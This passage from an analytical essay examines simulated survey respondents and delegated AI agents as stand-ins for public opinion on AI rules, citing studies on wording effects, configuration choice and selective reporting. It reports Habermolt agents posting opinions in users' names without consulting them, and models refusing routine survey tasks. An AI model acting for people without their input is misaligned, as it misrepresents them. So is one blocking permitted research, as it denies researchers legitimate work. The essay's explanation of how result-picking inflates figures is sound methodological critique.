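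Habermolt goes further, because its users choose to have an agent. It is a public website where AI agents deliberate for the people who set them up (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*).

1. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views, which the user can read and edit.
2. At intervals that the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion in the user's name without consulting them. A user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it interviews them on that topic first.
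3. Agents can propose consensus statements, and each agent ranks all the proposals. A voting rule that compares the proposals in pairs, the Schulze method, picks the current winner.
4. The user can rewrite or withdraw an opinion and change a ranking, after which the site recalculates the winner. A weekly email shows the user one recent action that a model considers especially likely to misrepresent them.

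By the time of the report, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the closest match in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unsupervised opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who give such interviews may differ from those who don't, but the pattern suggests that agents often defaulted to the model's own way of answering.

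Only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site ever revised one. Correcting an agent's notes changed its future opinions but not those it had already submitted elsewhere, so a more active agent left its user with more to correct. The researchers also had AI judges compare ten ways of producing a consensus statement across ten deliberations. The judges rated the site's own method the most representative, although its statements tended to be vague. Because the judges were models, as in the British study, the result doesn't show that users felt represented.

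Users authorise an agent by setting it up, which no one does for the persona that simulates them in a survey. The user knows that the agent will speak for them, can decline to have one, and can overrule it. People often give this kind of general permission, for instance to a lawyer or a member of parliament, without approving each decision in advance. An agent can therefore have authority even when its user hasn't read what it wrote.

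But people can let an agent speak for them without agreeing with everything it says. Habermolt's users may be unaware of most of the deliberations their agents join, so their silence can't count as tacit consent to a particular opinion. When a new proposal arrives, the site places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agent next reviews it, so users have a recorded position on a proposal that neither they nor their agents have considered. An agent that works from old notes can also repeat the mistake in Dworkin's painting example by holding its user on Wednesday to what they thought on Monday.

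Authorisation therefore solves part of the problem, and more of it when an agent interviews its user about the topic and gets approval before submitting anything. But it does so only for the people who signed up. A result from 159 agents is not evidence that anyone else consented, and Low and colleagues warn that agents which misrepresent their users could distort decisions while creating "the appearance of broad participation".

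### Evidence, justification and permission

Much of this dispute comes from treating three uses of a public-opinion result as one. Suppose again that the company's simulation is perfectly accurate and predicts 56% support for the rule on dangerous information.

The company can use the figure as evidence of how people would answer that question, and it doesn't need their consent to do so. The figure has to be accurate, and the company has to report the question's wording and say that the figure is a prediction.

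The company can also use the result in a *justification* of the rule. The 56% support is some reason to adopt it, since people are more likely to put up with a rule they like, but it doesn't show that the rule is fair to the toxicology student whose questions go unanswered. The company needs an argument that preventing serious harm justifies leaving those questions unanswered. Simulated people might help the company find arguments on both sides. If a persona points out that the rule would also stop a parent from learning which plants are poisonous, the objection is as good as it would be from a real parent, because its force doesn't depend on who made it.

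*Permission* to impose the rule, by contrast, depends entirely on who gave it. A company may not need the public's permission to set rules for its own product if it stays within the law and users can go elsewhere. A government that required citizens to use an assistant for public services would need authority from a legislature or a vote, and would have to answer to the people affected. If either announced that "the public chose this rule", it would be claiming a permission that neither 1,000 personas nor 1,000 survey respondents could have given.

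## Do simulated respondents react to wording as people do?

Unlike the objection about consent, the charge of compounding depends on how far a change of wording moves simulated respondents compared with real ones.

Researchers have found three ways that models react to wording differently from people. When a question is reworded, a model's answers may change when people's don't, stay the same when people's change, or shift in the opposite direction. In each case, simulation adds its own distortion. If models shifted exactly as people do, a silicon sample would pass on the framing effects of a human survey without adding any of its own, and the parity reply would be right about wording.

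### Loaded questions and misspelled ones

In the most direct test, from 2023, Tjuatja and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University took multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and made 2,578 pairs, each with an original and a modified version. In 739 of the pairs, the modification was a kind that usually shifts people's answers.

| Bias | Modification | What people tend to do | Pairs |
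|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Ask people whether they agree with a statement | Agree | 176 |
| Allow/forbid | Ask about forbidding instead of allowing | Hesitate to forbid what they would not allow | 40 |
| Response order | Reverse the list of options | Prefer options near the top | 271 |
| Opinion floating | Add "don't know" to a scale with a middle option | Leave the middle option if they have no view | 126 |
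| Odd/even scale | Remove the middle option | Move to the mild options on either side | 126 |

The other 1,839 pairs differed only in spelling. The team changed an occasional letter, swapped two letters inside a word, or scrambled everything between a word's first and last letters. Earlier research had found that such errors don't affect people's answers.

The team tested seven models from Meta's openly released Llama 2 family and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model answered each question 50 times, with some randomness so its answers could vary. For each bias, the researchers averaged the change in answers over all the pairs and checked whether it was statistically significant and in the same direction as in people. A humanlike model would have shown all five biases and ignored the misspellings.

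None of the nine models reacted to wording as people do. Some moved significantly in the opposite direction from people, and every model changed its answers significantly in response to some of the misspellings. The largest basic version of Llama 2 was the most humanlike, but misspellings still shifted its answers to the questions used to test for three of the five biases. Larger models were not consistently more humanlike than smaller ones.

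People who are sure of their opinions are harder to sway with wording. Tjuatja's team measured each model's uncertainty by the spread of its 50 answers, and in seven of the nine models this uncertainty was unrelated to how far the wording moved the answers. A designer therefore couldn't have used these models to find out which questions people have firm views on, though that would be very useful to know before a consultation.

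The team also compared the models' answers to the original questions with those of Pew's real respondents. Models that matched public opinion well did not necessarily react to wording as the public does. The two versions of GPT-3.5 matched it almost equally well but reacted very differently to the modified questions. Someone who validates a simulation against an existing poll therefore learns little about how accurate it would be under a different wording.

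The chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, reacted less than the base versions to most of the changes that bias people, especially changes in wording. This partly helps the defenders of simulation, because a designer using such a model would gain less from a loaded question than a pollster would. Tjuatja and colleagues suggest that the chat versions might suit someone who wants to simulate a "bias-resistant" person. But such a person resembles the idealised choosers of contractualist philosophy more than a member of the public. The chat versions also reacted more to misspellings. Where a misspelling had a significant effect on both versions of a model, the effect was larger in the chat version in 23 of 29 comparisons, and 81% larger on average.

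The experiment used models that are now old and gave them no personas, so the results describe their default answers rather than those of a silicon sample. No people answered the modified questions, so the team could check the direction of each shift but not its size. Some pairs also changed more than the framing. In one allow/forbid pair, the original asks whether voting is a privilege that can be limited if citizens don't meet some requirements, and the modified version asks whether it is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden in any way. A person could have good reasons for answering those two questions inconsistently. The test shows that nobody should assume a model reacts as people do, but not how far off a current model would be.

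### Small edits that change the meaning

A model can also fail to respond to a change in a question's substance. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, started from an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. They lightly edited 30 of the scenarios, sometimes by a single letter, so that each meant something different. Each of 374 Americans rated either the originals or the edited versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

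| Scenario and edit | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* him → to *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free *wrongfully* convicted prisoners → *rightfully* convicted ones | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray *cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The edits moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points but the models' ratings by only 0.42 to 1.25. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the edited ones. Schröder and colleagues argue that language models generalise to text that looks similar, whether or not it means something similar, and that the original scenarios probably resembled text in the models' training data.

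People were right to change their answers, so these are not framing effects. Some of the edits are absurd, such as one in which a person closes a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and newer models may well catch the difference between "shame" and "shave". But rules for AI systems often depend on small words. Under the company's rule, an AI system would withhold dangerous information even if the user gives an innocent reason. Replacing "even if" with "unless" would make the rule much milder. If simulated support barely changed, the company might conclude that the public doesn't care about the exception, when in fact the model had missed it.

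### A scale read backwards

The response format can distort simulated answers more than the question does. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) simulated 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey and asked them 42 of the survey's questions. For each question, Wang correlated the simulated country averages with the real ones. A negative correlation means the simulation tended to rank the countries in reverse order.

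With the better of two small open models, simulated results for countries were negatively correlated with the real ones on 11 questions. The strongest negative correlation, −0.82, was on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On that question, the simulation generally showed Europe's more accepting countries as less accepting than the others.

Ten of the 11 were among the 13 questions with reversed answer scales, such as those where 1 means "agree strongly" and 5 means "disagree strongly". People taking the survey see a card that labels the answers, but Wang's prompts for these questions gave only the range of numbers. The model seems to have treated higher numbers as more agreement. It therefore gave high numbers to countries it associated with tolerance, but under the survey's coding those numbers indicate intolerance.

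Wang tested this explanation on 22 questions by labelling the two ends of the scale in words and by adding or removing the respondent's country. With numbers alone, naming the country improved the rankings on ordinary questions and worsened them on reversed ones. With the ends labelled, naming the country improved the rankings on every ordinary question and on eight of the ten reversed questions in the main comparison. The same associations with a country could therefore produce a roughly correct ranking or a backwards one, depending on a few words in the answer scale.

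In the simulation's defense, the people and the model did not see the same question, and a careful designer would have included the labels. A minority of people also misread reversed scales. But a designer without human data would have had no reason to suspect a mistake, because the numbers in the backwards rankings looked ordinary. If a company asked personas to rate a rule from 1 to 5 without saying which end meant approval, it could adopt a rule that the personas had rejected.

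### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026) is much more favorable to simulation. It collects 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. An effect is the difference between the average answers of people who received different treatments, such as a persuasive message and no message. A framing effect is also a difference between two randomly chosen groups, so these results are directly relevant to wording.

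The team gave GPT-4 profiles of invented participants, along with the experimental material and the question, then compared the simulated answers across conditions as they would with real ones. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 over 476 effects and 105,165 participants, and 0.90 for unpublished studies. The published version also found high correlations for experiments that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the accuracy did not come only from results in that data.

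GPT-4 often ranked treatments well, which supports using personas to screen wordings before a human survey. In a commentary on the study, Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of an effect. Bickley reports that its estimates were about twice the real effects. Human forecasters also overestimate effect sizes, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz. The correlations were lower in a second collection of 606 effects from 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many interventions at once), but pooled expert forecasts did no better.

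*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The simulated effects were about two to three times as large as the human ones, and the models did worse on socially sensitive topics. Many frames for AI rules could involve an interaction, persuading one party while annoying the other.

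Effects twice as large as those in people are a problem for the parity reply. If GPT-4's exaggeration carried over to the wording of opinion questions, the company's 5-point gap between "allow" and "forbid" among human respondents would become 10 points in simulation, and a designer could gain about twice as much from choosing the wording as in a human poll. So even the best evidence that models react in the right direction partly supports the charge of compounding.

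Good predictions could also help someone manipulate a survey of real people. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's willingness to be vaccinated against COVID. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such content might still help someone pick the most effective harmful message from a set. A survey's sponsor could use the same ability to choose, from 200 fair-sounding questions, the one most likely to get the answer it wants. It could then ask 1,000 real people only that question and truthfully report that the answers came from humans.

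### How a high correlation can hide a large error

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Doubling every number in one set doesn't change it, and a single bad prediction among many good ones hardly affects it.

Suppose ten changes of wording move real support by 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, −4, −6, −8 and 5 points. A model predicts twice the real effect for each of the first nine changes and −5 points for the tenth. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, although none of them is correct. If the company's question uses the tenth change, the model's prediction is off by 10 points and has the wrong direction, despite the high correlation.

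Rescaling the predictions would remove the doubling but not the scatter. Suppose real effects have a standard deviation of 5 points and the model's predictions correlate with them at 0.85. Even after the best rescaling, the errors would have a standard deviation of 5 × √(1 − 0.85²), or about 2.6 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, about a third of the predictions would miss by more than 2.6 points, and about one in twenty would miss by more than 5 points, which was the size of the company's whole framing effect.

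Combining different questions can make a correlation look better still. When Wang combined all 42 questions and 30 countries, the correlation was 0.82. The median correlation for individual questions, including the 11 with negative correlations, was only 0.44. A model can raise the combined figure by reproducing differences between questions, such as higher numbers on a 0–10 scale than on a 1–5 scale. Ashokkumar and colleagues correlated effects instead of averages, so their result doesn't have this flaw. But a correlation across many experiments can still come partly from telling strong treatments from weak ones, which is easier than ranking ten versions of the same question.

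Models can underreact to wording as well as exaggerate its effect. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a test on thousands of experiments in which different readers saw different versions of a news headline. When GPT-4o-mini predicted how often a typical user would click on each version, its answers recovered only 39% of the human effect. Halving every simulated effect to correct for exaggeration would have reduced that to about 20%. The headline test differs from the survey experiments in model, task and outcome, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. A designer with a new question would therefore not know whether to shrink the simulated effect or enlarge it.

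In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren treat this as a problem of surrogacy, asking when an effect on model answers can stand in for the effect on people. Surrogate measures in medicine raise a similar problem, since a drug can lower cholesterol without preventing heart attacks. *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (2026) tested 11 interventions on GPT, Claude and Gemini models and found that models could reproduce people's existing patterns of response but still get the effects of the interventions wrong. The problem is therefore not confined to older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, in which Tjuatja's team had found much the same with survey wording three years earlier.

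### Whether newer models do better

Some newer models get the size of an effect roughly right. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with an AI-generated credibility label. The label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings and 0.2% in GPT-5.2's. Across headlines, labels and political groups, the changes in GPT-5.2's ratings correlated at 0.86 with the changes in people's. A much smaller Llama model got the direction right but greatly exaggerated the effect. This is only one experiment, and a credibility label adds information, which a pure change of wording does not. Still, it shows that not all language models double the effect as GPT-4 did.

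Two psychometric audits in 2026 give less reason to expect steady progress. These check whether a set of answers, as a whole, behaves like a real survey, including how often people choose each answer and how answers to different questions are related. In August, *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work. The models reproduced the direction of the relationships in the human data. But on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the best model scored 0.81, while a conventional statistical method fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82. The real answers of the 100 people the models were imitating scored 0.89.

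The August audit also had the same models answer in English instead of Lithuanian, a change that a designer might consider harmless. Their answers shifted by an average of 0.26 points per question on five- or seven-point scales, which is enough to matter in a close result. However, no employees answered in English, and translation can change people's answers too, so the shift can't be separated into simulation error and an effect that people would show too.

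In October, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) extended the comparison to 47 models that generate text, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and it didn't score higher by that much in any line. The models ran with little or no extended reasoning, which may have lowered some of their scores. A second group of 100 real employees also scored below the best models, so with samples of this size the overall score can't show whether a model is better or worse than another group of people.

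The October audit also tested 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for every point on a rating scale instead of writing an answer. Averaged over the sample, these probabilities came much closer to how often people chose each answer than the same models' rounded answers did. But most of the text-generating models were better at reproducing how people's answers to different questions correlate. A designer who checked only the percentages for each question would miss this weakness in the decision models.

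The direction of scales had caused problems here too. Agreeing with 13 of the 68 questions lowers the score, so researchers reverse those answers before analysing them. The original scoring had reversed the human answers but not the models'. Correcting this changed the ranking of the models, though not the audit's main conclusion. Specialists in measurement overlooked the reversed scales, and a company in a hurry could easily do the same.

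Neither audit tested how people and models react to different wordings of the same question. The audits show that a newer model does not necessarily imitate survey respondents better, but a model could get better at predicting framing effects without its overall score rising.

Training a model on past experiments may help more than waiting for a better general model. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. After they trained models on part of this data, the best model's predictions for new studies were 36% closer to the human distribution of answers. Training on some conditions of a study improved predictions for its other conditions by 71%. But such training doesn't always help with new wordings. Schröder and colleagues tested Centaur, a version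 of Llama 3.1 already trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. It handled the edited moral scenarios about as badly as ordinary Llama 3.1.

Questions about AI systems may be especially hard to simulate because developers train chat models on how to handle these subjects. When a persona is asked whether an assistant should withhold dangerous information, the answer comes from a model whose developer probably trained it to do so. Safety training can also stop a model from answering at all. Tjuatja and colleagues tried to include GPT-4 in their experiment but rarely got valid answers, which they thought was probably due to OpenAI's safeguards. If training makes a model favour withholding information however the question is worded, simulated support for the company's rule could look both high and insensitive to wording. Researchers could test this by giving both versions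 of the question to people and to personas, but none of these studies made this comparison for the values of an AI system.

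## How much control over the result the designer gains

A pollster and the designer of a simulated survey both choose the wording. The designer also chooses the simulation's configuration, and any change in the results from varying it is simulation error. How much this matters depends on how far the results move and how many versions the designer can try.

### 252 simulations of the same 85 people

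Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, made the most systematic test. It starts with 85 people who had filled in two psychological questionnaires. One measured belief in a just world, meaning the belief that people generally get what they deserve. The other asked for gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Nine language models then answered as these people, while Cummins varied four things:

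- the model;
- its setting, which was low or high reasoning effort for four of the models and one of four temperatures for the other five (a higher temperature makes answers more random);
- the persona, which contained nothing, only age and gender, or a full profile with items such as education, income and politics;
- the batching, with all eight items in one prompt, one questionnaire at a time, or one item at a time.

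Combining the 28 combinations of models and settings with three kinds of persona and three kinds of batching gives 252 configurations. Cummins judged each on three criteria.

| Criterion | Benchmark | Result across configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking people: correlation between real and simulated scores | 1 is a perfect match | −0.24 to 0.40 (just world); −0.29 to 0.22 (gut feelings) |
| Spread of answers: distance between real and simulated distributions | 0.05 and 0.03 between random halves of the real people | 0.19 and 0.07 on average |
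| Correlation between the two questionnaires | 0.26 in the real people | −0.40 to 0.78 |

On the third criterion, small changes to the setup were enough that a researcher could have found a strong positive correlation between the two attitudes, no correlation, or a negative one. With full profiles and one item at a time, GPT-3.5 gave a correlation of 0.24 at a temperature of 1, which was almost exactly right. The correlation was −0.18 at a temperature of 1.5 and zero at 0.5.

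Configurations that did well on one criterion did not reliably do well on another. Those that ranked people more accurately on the just-world questionnaire tended to reproduce the correlation between the two questionnaires less accurately. A configuration that matched the spread of answers on one questionnaire was not noticeably more likely to match the spread on the other. A designer can therefore defend almost any configuration by pointing to a criterion on which it does well.

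The range looks worse than it is, because 85 people are a noisy benchmark. When Cummins split them randomly into halves and used one half as the benchmark, the correlation in the other half was typically off by 0.24, and the simulated correlations by 0.26. So an average configuration did about as well as another 40 or so real people. In an average split, fewer than half of the configurations were more accurate than the other human half, but in 99.7% of splits at least one was. Someone who already has the human answer and can pick the configuration afterwards can nearly always show a simulation that looks more accurate than a second sample of people.

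The range was just as wide among the 31 usable configurations with the temperature at zero, which removes most of the randomness in the models' answers, so it was not mainly due to chance.

### A well-known result under other settings

The second study re-examines the work that introduced silicon sampling. In that work, Argyle's team used GPT-3 to predict votes and also to fill in one missing fact about a survey participant from the others, such as church attendance from age, party and education. The team did this for 11 facts, then measured how strongly each pair of facts went together among real people and in the simulated answers. The two sets of measurements correlated at 0.72.

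Cummins repeated the exercise on 500 of the participants with 66 configurations of newer models, varying the setting, the style of the prompt and the amount of information. Thirteen configurations produced no usable result because some models refused to predict a person's gender, age or race. Across the other 53, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Leaving out gender, age and race allowed all 66 to be analysed and widened the range to 0.01–0.86.

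Argyle's result was therefore better than a typical configuration's, but not the best available. On a second measure, the average gap between real and simulated associations, it did better than all 53 configurations. An admirer and a sceptic could each have honestly reported one configuration for this task and reached opposite conclusions.

A rule excluding odd settings would have removed a very good configuration as well as a poor one. Defenders might say that no serious researcher would use a temperature of 1.5, for instance, which sometimes produced nonsense. GPT-3.5 at that temperature, with full information and a prompt written as a short narrative, was the best configuration in the second study. In the first study, the same model and temperature with full profiles did worse than about three quarters of the configurations at recovering the correlation between the questionnaires.

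Both studies measure how closely a simulation resembles human data. They don't show how many points a designer could add to support for a policy, which is what the company would care about.

### Two models, two publics

Pew Research Center simulated 6,700 members of its regular survey panel and had these digital twins answer a questionnaire that the real members had answered in January 2026. Each twin had an unusually rich persona, made up of a long list of personal details, 71 of the member's answers to an earlier survey of political attitudes, and a commentary on the profile that GPT-5.1 had written in the role of a social scientist. The twins answered the questions one at a time, and the prompt included their previous answers.

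The whole survey ran once on GPT-5.1 and once on Claude Opus 4.6. The average error was 13.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 11.4 for Opus, which suggests that the two simulations were of similar, mediocre quality. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) summarises the wider project, which concludes that digital twins estimate the public mood poorly. Despite their similar average errors, the two models gave very different pictures of public opinion on particular questions.

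| Share who... | People | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| are dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| think most big issues have clear solutions | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| think abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| approve of Trump very strongly (his 2024 voters only) | 65% | 46% | 88% |

Switching the model turns a majority into a minority on both abortion and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Among real Republicans and people who lean Republican, 74% viewed Kennedy favourably. Opus put the figure at 85%, while GPT-5.1 had 63% viewing him unfavourably.

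Neither model was consistently better, so a designer could choose either without having to justify using a worse one. Someone who checked the two models against the first question in the table would pick Opus, and someone who used the second would pick GPT-5.1. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists 23 questions on which at least one model came within five points of the real answers, and the two models mostly succeeded on different ones. Pew found no topic or type of question on which either model was particularly strong.

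The direction of the difference was partly predictable. GPT-5.1 tended to choose the ends of a scale, such as "extremely" and "not at all", while Opus tended to choose options like "somewhat" and "about right". For example, 68% of real people were concerned about the price of gasoline, split evenly between "very" and "somewhat" concerned. Both models simulated nearly everyone as concerned, but GPT-5.1 mostly answered "very" and Opus mostly answered "somewhat". A company that wanted to report *strong* support for its rule on dangerous information could therefore choose GPT-5.1 before running the survey.

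### The order of the facts in a persona

Changing the model is a visible decision, but hardly anybody would notice a change in the order of the facts it is given about a respondent. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested the effect of that order in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, an unfinished draft. They simulated answers to 30 policy questions from a large American academic survey. For 200 of the survey's respondents, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts in the same words, but shuffled the order of the facts 100 times.

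The gap between the highest and lowest support for a policy ranged from 5.9 points, on increasing border patrols, to 19.9 points, on allowing abortion only after rape or incest or to save the mother's life. It exceeded ten points on 13 of the 30 issues. The order decided which side had the majority on two of them. Support for cutting police spending ranged from 36% to 52%, and support for joining the Trans-Pacific trade agreement ranged from 44% to 58%.

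These are extremes from 100 runs, and most runs fell much closer together. On a typical issue the standard deviation was about two points, and some of that may be ordinary randomness in the answers. The draft's shuffling test covered only GPT-3.5, an old model. Its accuracy comparison covered a wide range of models, and the simulated majority was on the same side as the real one on 19 to 28 of the 30 issues, depending on the model.

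A designer who wanted to make the right choices would struggle to identify them. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) found that more detailed personas brought no clear overall benefit in two open models, and often a significant loss. Enns, in *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, tried a newer model with step-by-step reasoning and added each person's voting record and an attitude question, but accuracy didn't reliably improve and sometimes fell. That report comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result, but its findings agree with Cummins's.

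A configuration that works on familiar questions may not work on new ones. In the Verasight report *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested a system called THESEUS. Its results were within about two points of a real poll on presidential approval and on which party people would vote for in Congress, but they were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. A question about when an AI assistant should withhold information belongs in the second group.

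### The highest of twenty

Suppose the company can think of many defensible ways to run its simulation, each with a slightly different prompt, persona, setting or model. Across all of them, support for the rule averages 48%, with a standard deviation of 6 points and roughly a bell curve. The company needs more than 50%. If it runs n of these variants and keeps the most favourable one, the result it should expect is

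48 + 6 × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a standard bell curve. This is about 1.16 for five draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

| Variants tried | Expected highest | Expected lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 5 | 55% | 41% |
| 20 | 59% | 37% |
| 100 | 63% | 33% |

By trying 20 variants, the same company could report either that 59% of the public supports the rule or that 63% does not. Most of the gain comes from the early variants, so a designer needs little computing or time. Going from one variant to five adds seven points, while going from 20 to 100 adds only four.

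The result depends on the assumed standard deviation of 6 points. If the company changed only the order of the facts in each persona, the figures from Shor and colleagues suggest a standard deviation nearer 2, and the highest of 20 results would be about 52%, still a thin majority. If it could also change the model, 6 points might be too low, since Pew Research Center's two results on abortion were 14 points apart. The calculation also treats the variants as independent. Twenty prompts for one model will tend to produce errors in the same direction, so the designer would have less variation to choose from than the table implies.

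The company now publishes its 59%, and adds that it simulated 10,000 people. The usual margin of error for a percentage p from n answers is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which here comes to about 1 point. A reader will take "59%, plus or minus 1" to mean that public support almost certainly lies between 58% and 60%. What it means is that if the company drew another 10,000 personas and ran the same configuration, it would probably get a figure within a point of this one. The formula holds the configuration fixed, so it cannot register that the company tried 20 and kept one. Nearly two thirds of the possible variants would have shown no majority at all.

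Adding personas makes this worse, because the margin of error shrinks while the model's bias stays the same. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a question on which the true figure is 40% and the model's average is 60%. With a handful of simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include the true figure. By about 18 answers it no longer does, and each further answer makes the wrong figure look more certain.

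The proposed remedy is to limit the number of simulated answers. The limit is the largest number at which the confidence intervals still contain the known human results on past questions about as often as they should. After an adjustment, that number also estimates how many real respondents the model is worth. On American opinion questions, the best of eight models, GPT-4o, was worth about 58. A poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points, and printing that margin beside the company's 59% would have been far more honest. Even this margin assumes one fixed model and prompt, so it covers the model's ordinary error but not the effect of picking the best of 20.

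After the 2024 election, one of Aaru's founders said he was happy enough with its forecast because the results were "within margin of error". Silver Bulletin calls that term meaningless for a sample of AI agents.

### Choices that nobody meant to exploit

A designer who runs 20 variants and hides 19 fits Seth Baum's description of a clever manipulator. But the same result can reach the public even if no one behaves badly.

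Suppose the company's team runs its simulation and gets 43%. Somebody reads a few of the answers, thinks the personas sound oddly hostile to technology companies, and rewrites the template. The second run gives 47%. Somebody else notices that the model was on its lowest reasoning setting and changes it. The third run gives 54%. Each correction was reasonable, but 54% looks about right to everyone, so they stop without looking for faults in that run.

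With the same bell curve as before, each run has a 37% chance of landing above 50%. A team that keeps fixing and rerunning the simulation until it gets a majority will need fewer than three runs on average, and the figure it reports will average 54%, six points above the average of all the variants. The team may believe that it ran a single simulation and only fixed a couple of bugs along the way.

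Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths, and Cummins warns that social scientists are running into it with silicon samples, probably without noticing. Some trial and error is unavoidable. Even Pew Research Center, which had no stake in either model doing well, spent weeks testing configurations on its January survey before settling on one. But Pew had real answers to the same questions, and it published the errors.

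Selection can also happen between teams. If 20 consultancies each run one honest simulation of the company's question and a journalist reports the most striking result, the published figure is again about 59%, or about 37% if the journalist prefers a story about opposition to the rule. None of the consultancies did anything wrong, and none could have prevented this alone.

A single run with no repairs and no selection avoids this bias, but its result depends heavily on chance. One variant drawn at random would give a result between 36% and 60% about 95% of the time. The designer's choice of variant would then determine the result, even though the designer couldn't control what it would be. This somewhat eases concern about the designer's motives, but it doesn't help the people who have to live with the rule.

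A designer can give up the choice by averaging across the options. The co-founder of Electric Twin, another company that simulates survey respondents, told Silver Bulletin that Electric Twin combines several predictions for each respondent, made with different models and prompts. In the example, this would bring the company back to about 48%. Someone still has to decide which models and prompts to include, and averaging doesn't correct an error that they all share.

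Designers can also choose the configuration that best matches human answers, but this requires many respondents. Cummins chose the best configuration using half of the human respondents and tested it on the other half. In the first study, which had 85 people, the chosen configuration produced a correlation of 0.169 in the first half, close to the human value of 0.165. In the second half it produced −0.02, while the human value was 0.36. In the second study, which had 500 people, the chosen configuration's match with the human pattern fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. A team with a small human sample could therefore follow good practice and still end up overconfident.

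### What pollsters can do, and what it costs them

Pollsters have similar freedom. They decide how to find respondents, whom to count as a likely voter and how to weight the answers, and Silver Bulletin acknowledges that these decisions can change published results dramatically. Once the interviews are over, a pollster can easily try 20 weighting schemes in an afternoon and keep the one they like best without anyone outside the office knowing.

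Selection predates language models, but a pollster works with a fixed set of answers, while the designer of a simulation can discard the answers and generate new ones. If 49% of 1,000 people said yes, weighting can lift that by a few points, as it did for Nate Cohn's five pollsters, but reaching 63% would take a very strange weighting scheme.

A pollster has to pay for each new set of human answers. Tewari reports in *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, so 20 separate surveys would cost hundreds of thousands. The pollster could save money by dividing one sample of 1,000 among 20 wordings. With only 50 respondents per wording, chance alone would inflate the highest result, but the published margin of error would be 14 points, and any competent reader would see that the figure was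 unreliable. A simulation can give every wording 10,000 personas, so its designer can try many wordings without widening the margin of error.

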